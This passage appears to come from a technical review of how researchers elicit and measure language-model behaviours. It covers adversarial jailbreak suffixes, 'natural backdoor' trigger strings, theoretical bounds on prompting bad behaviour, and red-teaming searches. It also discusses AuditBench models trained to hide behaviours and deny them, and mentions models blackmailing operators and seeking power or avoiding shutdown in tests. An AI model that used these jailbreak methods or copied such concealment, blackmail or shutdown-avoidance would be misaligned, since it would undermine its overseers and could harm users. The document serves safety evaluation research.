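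Zhong and colleagues tested BERT, a model that fills in blanks, on about 34,000 facts covering 41 relations, such as a person's place of birth. For each relation, they used up to 1,000 other facts to search for one prompt that would work for every fact. AutoPrompt searched over real tokens. Their own method, OptiPrompt, adjusted the embeddings directly, so its prompts were lists of numbers that nobody could type as text.

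OptiPrompt still got 19.9% of the facts right on a copy of BERT with random weights, while AutoPrompt got 0.0%. Nearly all of OptiPrompt's correct answers came from giving the most common answer for a relation every time. For example, the answer to 72% of the questions about continents was "Antarctica", so a prompt that always produced this word got 72% of them right.

The experiment therefore shows that a continuous prompt can make a random network, which has learned no facts, give a common answer. It doesn't show that real tokens can do this, or that one prompt can make such a network output many different facts. AutoPrompt's score of zero doesn't rule out real tokens doing so, because the researchers thought the search was just harder on a random network.

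A continuous prompt can hold far more information than a prompt of the same length made of real tokens. Five embeddings of 768 numbers each, stored at 16 bits per number, hold about 61,000 bits, while five tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 hold about 74 bits. Results from continuous prompts, including the untypable suffixes that Zhao and colleagues used, therefore can't show what a string of real tokens could force a model to output.

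Prompts made of real tokens can still encode some of the answer. For six relations, AutoPrompt's prompts made the trained BERT give the most common answer more than 95% of the time. To measure the effect on accuracy, Zhong and colleagues separated out the facts that simple models could guess using only the training examples.

| Prompt | All facts | Guessable facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
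| Written by hand | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt beat the handwritten prompts by 27 percentage points on the guessable facts but by only 2 on the others, so most of the model's apparent extra knowledge could have come from the examples used in the search.

### How much twenty tokens can carry

A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can take 32,000^20 forms. Choosing one of them conveys

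20 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 299 bits,

which is the most that a search can write into the prompt.

Take a target string with a probability of 2^−100. A string of 16 tokens, the average length in Zou and colleagues' exact-string test, has this probability if each token has a chance of about one in 76. Now suppose that every suffix gave the model a separate, independent chance of 2^−100 of producing the string. The expected number of suffixes that produce it would be

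2^299 × 2^−100 = 2^199,

or roughly 10^60. Even if no suffix had any particular connection with the string, a vast number would still produce it.

The calculation shows that a working suffix can exist for a short target even if the model has no tendency to produce that target. It is idealised, because a real model's replies to different suffixes are not independent, and training may have made some strings unlikely after every input. It also does not measure how hard it is to find a working suffix. GCG evaluates 256,000 (about 2^18) candidates in a run, so if it picked them at random, its chance of success would be about 2^−82. GCG succeeds because the loss guides its search, which means that real models are far more orderly than the calculation assumes.

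The number of possible suffixes also limits what they can force. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that short prompts can't make a model produce every long answer, because there are fewer prompts than answers. For a fixed request, each suffix can give a probability of at least one half to no more than two strings. Together, all 20-token suffixes can therefore do this for at most one in 16,000 of the possible 21-token strings. Nearly all of those strings are gibberish, so the limit doesn't rule out any particular sentence. But a suffix is too short to spell out an arbitrary answer of several hundred tokens, so the model has to supply much of a long, specific reply.

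A tester can check how much an elicited answer depends on the search by also running the search on false targets. If GCG elicits a false answer as quickly and as often as the true one, the elicited answer is no evidence of what the model knows. In *Talking Nonsense*, harmful texts were no harder to elicit than harmless ones, which suggests that success on an exact harmful string often reflects the power of the search.

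### What a universal suffix adds

A universal suffix answers the objection better. Zou and colleagues' suffix for Llama-2 worked on 84% of requests that weren't used in the search, so the search couldn't have put the answers to those requests into the suffix. If a suffix optimised on 25 films makes the streaming model correctly name the murderer in 100 others, the names must come from the model.

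This shows that the model has the information and that one change to the input is enough to make the model output it, but not that the model would output it for a customer who types an ordinary question. The search still supplies the instruction to comply, and 299 bits are more than enough for that.

The argument depends on testing new requests. Yu and colleagues derived a limit on how far a prompt's success rate on a random sample of requests can differ from its rate on all requests of that kind. They count a success when the loss on the desired answer is low enough. For prompts of up to m tokens, a vocabulary of T and a sample of N requests, the difference is at most

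(√(8m ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))) / √N,

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 20 tokens, a vocabulary of 32,000, 25 requests and δ = 0.05, this comes to 8.4. Two success rates can never differ by more than 1, so the formula guarantees nothing here. Lowering the limit to 0.1 would take about 176,000 requests.

Yu and colleagues also prove that, for some models and sets of requests, a prompt can succeed on a random sample of the requests and fail on almost all the others, so a more careful formula couldn't remove the problem for all models. A 20-token prompt is enough to do this for a sample of 25 requests. Their proof uses a specially constructed model, and ordinary chat models may behave much better, but success on the requests used in the search can't establish that.

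A separate test on new requests avoids the issue because the tester fixes the suffix beforehand. The margin of error on 84 successes in 100 is then about seven percentage points. The new requests should also differ in kind from the old ones. AdvBench contains many near-duplicates, so a suffix could appear to work on new requests because it carries information about a topic they share with the old ones.

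### Strings that contain no request

GCG suffixes normally follow a readable request, which tells the model what to write about. Rando and Vaiter (2026) removed the request in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*. They started with 100 exclamation marks and changed one token at a time, keeping a change if it made a harmful opening more likely. The search used no gradients and evaluated up to 100,000 strings for each of 50 target openings.

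A judge model scored the replies from 1 to 10 for harmfulness and for how well they fitted the target. A target counted as a success if any reply during the search received 10 for both. The success rate was 52% on Gemma 7B, 62% on Llama-2-7B, 64% on Qwen2.5-7B and 90% on Mistral 7B. These models assigned much lower probabilities to the strings than to ordinary text.

Rando and Vaiter call such strings *natural backdoors*. A backdoor is usually a hidden trigger that somebody trained into a model, but they suggest that these triggers arose during training without anyone planting them. The strings are easy to find, which is some evidence that they are common.

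Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the search forced the opening and the model then continued as it would after a response prefix. One hundred tokens can hold about 1,500 bits, five times as many as a usual suffix and far more than forcing a short opening requires. The low probability of the strings doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because a string that forces an output would also be improbable.

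To help test whether training left triggers for harmful behaviour in particular, researchers could use the same search to force harmless or false openings of the same length from the same models, or run it on a network with random weights. If these searches succeeded as often as those for harmful openings, there would be little reason to think that training had left such triggers. The coherent harmful text after the opening does come from the model, but prefix attacks had already shown that models can produce it.

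### How a short prompt can bring out a rare behaviour

An elicited output may have little to do with the model, and even one that does come from the model can be extremely rare without the prompt. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, a short prompt can make such a rare behaviour dominant.

They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

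P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule. After a prompt s, the odds in favour of the bad component are

[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)].

If the prompt consists of sentences that the bad component would typically write, each sentence raises the logarithm of these odds by at least β on average. Suppose α is one in a billion and β is 10. The log odds start at −20.7 and reach +9.3 after three sentences, so the odds are then about 11,000 to one in favour of the bad component.

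In the theorem, every text has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and γ is a negative number that the bad component's average score never exceeds. A prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε exists, with a length in sentences of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

With the same α and β, and with ε = 0.1, this is 2.4 sentences. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

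- the bad component has a positive weight, however small;
- it continues to behave badly on average after every possible prompt;
- on text that it writes, the two components stay at least β apart per sentence on average, no matter how long the text gets.

The last two conditions are hard to meet. A language model gives nearly every string some tiny probability, but it may not contain a component that would keep misbehaving. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that every output has a short prompt that makes it likely.

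Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the components of a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2-13B-Chat to be disagreeable and used it in place of the bad component. When they prompted the original model with sentences from this copy, its behaviour shifted after about three sentences, close to their estimate. This result agrees with the theory but doesn't establish that the original model is a mixture of components.

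Because the formula uses the logarithm of α, a fall in α from one in a billion to one in a trillion would lengthen the required prompt by only 0.7 sentences. A tester may therefore find a short prompt that elicits a behaviour even if the behaviour almost never appears without it.

Prompt length is also a poor way to compare models, because β can differ between them. The researchers estimated that β was about five times as large in the chat model as in the version without safety training. They suggest that safety training may make a behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

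### Readable prompts can supply the answer too

Wolf and colleagues' prompts are readable, but they demonstrate the behaviour under test. Natural prompts can supply the output even more directly. "Repeat after me: the gardener is the murderer" works for any name, and such a prompt can carry far more than 299 bits because it has no fixed length. Li and colleagues' investigator used instructions like this to elicit exact harmful strings. Similarly, a role-play that asks for a villain's opinions shows that the model can write a villain, but not that it holds those opinions.

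Sometimes a prompt favours an answer in a way that is hard to see from its wording. Zhong and colleagues looked at a handwritten prompt that gave a person's name and continued "has the position of", leaving a blank for BERT to fill. BERT answered "bishop" for 9.5% of the people. An earlier method had selected a version with "a" before the blank because it scored better on training examples. With that version, BERT answered "bishop" for 50.9% of the people, although only 27.3% were bishops.

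Testers can screen prompts automatically. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a filter model on pairs of user queries, labelled to show which query was trying harder to get bad behaviour. During their search, they gave the lowest possible reward to any query the filter flagged as too explicit. Without the filter, many of the violations they found looked like the result of jailbreak attempts. The filter's strictness is adjustable, so testers should report the setting they used.

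In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) apply a similar rule to confessions. They count a model as confessing to a hidden behaviour only if it describes the behaviour in response to an unrelated prompt, not if it merely agrees with an accusation.

In a swap test, which needs no extra model, the tester changes only the name, opinion or action in the prompt. If a scenario that made the model accuse the gardener makes it accuse the butler after the swap, the model is following the prompt. If it still names the gardener, or corrects the tester, the answer is more likely to be its own.

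### Forecasting rare behaviours from sampled queries

A prompt that passes these checks is still little evidence of how often the behaviour occurs. The prefix inequality and PRBO give lower bounds on the behaviour's probability for single prompts, but forecasting its frequency across a whole service also requires a sample of the service's queries.

Small samples miss rare failures, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate from queries that have not yet produced any. They measure each query's elicitation probability p and estimate how the highest one grows as the number of queries n increases. Their method assumes that

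log(1/n) = aψ + b, where ψ = −log(−log p),

and p is the probability that one query in n exceeds. The constants a and b come from a straight line through the ten highest scores in the sample.

This means that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. If one query in 100 has a −log p below 8 and one in 1,000 has a −log p below 6, the factor is 0.75, which gives the following forecast.

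| Number of queries | −log p | Highest expected elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6 | 0.25% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.5 | 1.1% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.4 | 3.4% |

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for dangerous chemical or biological information, then used small samples to predict the results for larger ones. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Their method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of all their tests of it, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

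They also tested behaviour without hostile users. They generated 100,000 system prompts giving the model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do in an open-ended task.

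Most of the misuse forecasts concern the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little computation to measure. When the researchers sampled whole replies and searched them for a keyword, the forecasts remained fairly accurate, but these experiments were smaller.

The main limitation of these forecasts is that they depend on the source of the queries. Jones and colleagues drew the small and large samples from the same distribution, so they didn't test what happens when users change their behaviour. A forecast based on queries written by an attacking model estimates the risk from more such queries, not from those of ordinary customers. The researchers also argue that optimised prompts can reveal failures too rare to occur in practice and still miss others. A developer could use a search to find kinds of failure, then a representative sample to estimate how common they are.

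### Searching for categories of ordinary queries

Rahn and colleagues take an approach between these two methods, searching for a category of queries that causes failures, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles", instead of one exact prompt. In a March 2026 summary, they argue that fixed test sets miss rare failures, while prompt optimisation finds strings real users are unlikely to type. If many queries in a category cause a violation, a new query of the same kind probably will too.

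They collected 1.4 million opening messages from public data sets and had a language model describe each one with ten short statements. They used these to train one model that generates realistic categories and another that writes queries to fit them. A third model scores how badly a reply violates a given principle. The researchers used two search methods:

- Category-level reinforcement learning trains the category generator to produce categories with high scores.
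- Query-category iteration keeps the five worst query-reply pairs found so far, has a language model describe what the queries have in common, and samples new queries from all or part of that description.

The reinforcement learning method trains only the category generator. The model that writes the queries stays the same, so it can't learn to produce strange wordings that happen to work.

The study covered seven models and 12 principles based on part of Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. The researchers scored only some combinations of model and principle. They compared methods on all 12 principles with Llama-3.1-8B, and on three principles with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-30B and GPT-4.1-Mini. Each search could send up to 102,400 queries to the target model. In every comparison, both methods found categories with higher average violation scores than random sampling did.

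On support for illegal activity with GPT-4.1-Mini, for example, the best random category averaged −1.63, while the two methods reached 2.40 and 2.13. These scores have no natural unit, so they can't be read as rates. They also come from searches without the filter, so some of the queries may have asked for bad behaviour.

The searches with the filter found behaviours that an ordinary user could encounter. GPT-4.1-Mini often recommended contraband when asked for a list of prison survival items. Claude Sonnet 4 offered sexist stereotypes when asked for funny names for women's courses, and wrote as if recalling a childhood in China when asked for an essay about the Spring Festival. A behaviour could also depend on several attributes of the prompt together. For example, Llama-3.1-8B was much more likely to predict that AI would rule humanity if the request for a timeline of the future was in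 Chinese and asked for a list.

To turn a category into a frequency, a developer needs two more numbers:

rate in all traffic ≥ share of queries in the category × violation rate within it.

If one query in 100,000 asks the streaming service for films with clever endings, and the model gives away an ending in 30% of its replies to these queries, this category produces three violations per million queries. The total may be higher because other categories can also cause violations. Rahn and colleagues scored each category on only 16 queries, so the category with the highest measured violation rate will rank first partly by luck. A developer should therefore measure its rate again with new queries.

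### From isolated failures to a propensity

Red-teaming a model and inferring its propensities have different standards of proof. A red-teamer needs only one clear failure to show that safety training hasn't ruled out a behaviour. Anthropic's demonstration that models would blackmail their operators in constructed scenarios is evidence of this kind. It doesn't show whether a model was playing a role, misunderstanding the situation or pursuing a goal of its own. These explanations imply different behaviour elsewhere, so inferring a propensity requires stating a hypothesis about what drives the model's choices and testing it in new situations.

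A simple average over test prompts can be misleading about a model's tendencies. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that such a score depends on the mix of situations in the test and can confuse tendencies with abilities. In their example, a model has to choose the pot with more money but may prefer red objects to blue ones. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200 instead, only a strong preference for red leads to the wrong choice. A model that fails the first task and passes the second probably has a slight preference, which its average score of 50% would not reveal.

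They express this as

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)),

where θ is the strength of the propensity, and l and u are the limits between which it does little harm on a given task. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, a sets how sharply success falls off at the limits, and A scales the highest value to 1. The probability of success is about one half at either limit. A language model estimates the limits for each task from a written rubric, and the researchers then find the θ that best explains the model's successes and failures.

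The researchers tested models for colour preference, appetite for risk, extraversion and willingness to answer without knowing. Estimates of these tendencies from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and combining them with measures of ability improved the predictions. However, the researchers had deliberately pushed the models towards one extreme or the other, so the method may work less well for weak tendencies that nobody induced.

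It is hard to check whether a test has found a real tendency, because nobody knows the full list of a model's tendencies. Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to have hidden behaviours that the researchers chose. Their AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to admit it.

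An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the agent had only ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used another model to write many varied prompts at once, then returned all the replies.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Used by the agent alone | With many varied prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | – |
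| Continuing plain text without the chat format | 34.5–35.0% | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 34.5–35.0% | 53.2% |
| Response prefixes | 34.5–35.0% | 51.6% |

The tools helped only when the agent could use them on many varied prompts. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents. The gains were modest on models trained on conversations, and largely disappeared when those models also had the stronger training against confessing. None of the 13 set-ups used gradient-optimised suffixes, so the benchmark can't show how such suffixes would compare.

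These results support using varied prompts to discover what to test next. Even after a correct guess, the tester would still need to sample ordinary conversations to estimate how often the behaviour occurs, partly because two of the three tools work outside the normal exchange between user and assistant.

### What each kind of input can establish

The table applies these points to the three questions that testers ask. It assumes that the tester has checked the judge's verdicts.

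| Question | Optimised suffix | Natural prompt | What a failed search leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: does any input produce the behaviour? | Yes, for the model and settings tested. New requests or false targets can show whether the content came from the model. | Yes, if the prompt doesn't supply the behaviour itself. | A different target, wording, position or search method might succeed. |
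| Feasibility: could a realistic attacker find such an input? | Yes, if attackers have the weights or the frozen suffix works on their target. | Yes, for attackers with the same access, skill and number of tries as the tester. | An attacker with more time, computation or knowledge of the model might succeed. |
| Frequency: how often does the behaviour appear in ordinary use? | No direct evidence, because ordinary users don't type such strings. | A rate, if the tester samples prompts that represent real use. A prompt found by searching gives no rate by itself. | The behaviour may still occur, either too rarely for the sample to detect or on kinds of query that the sample left out. |
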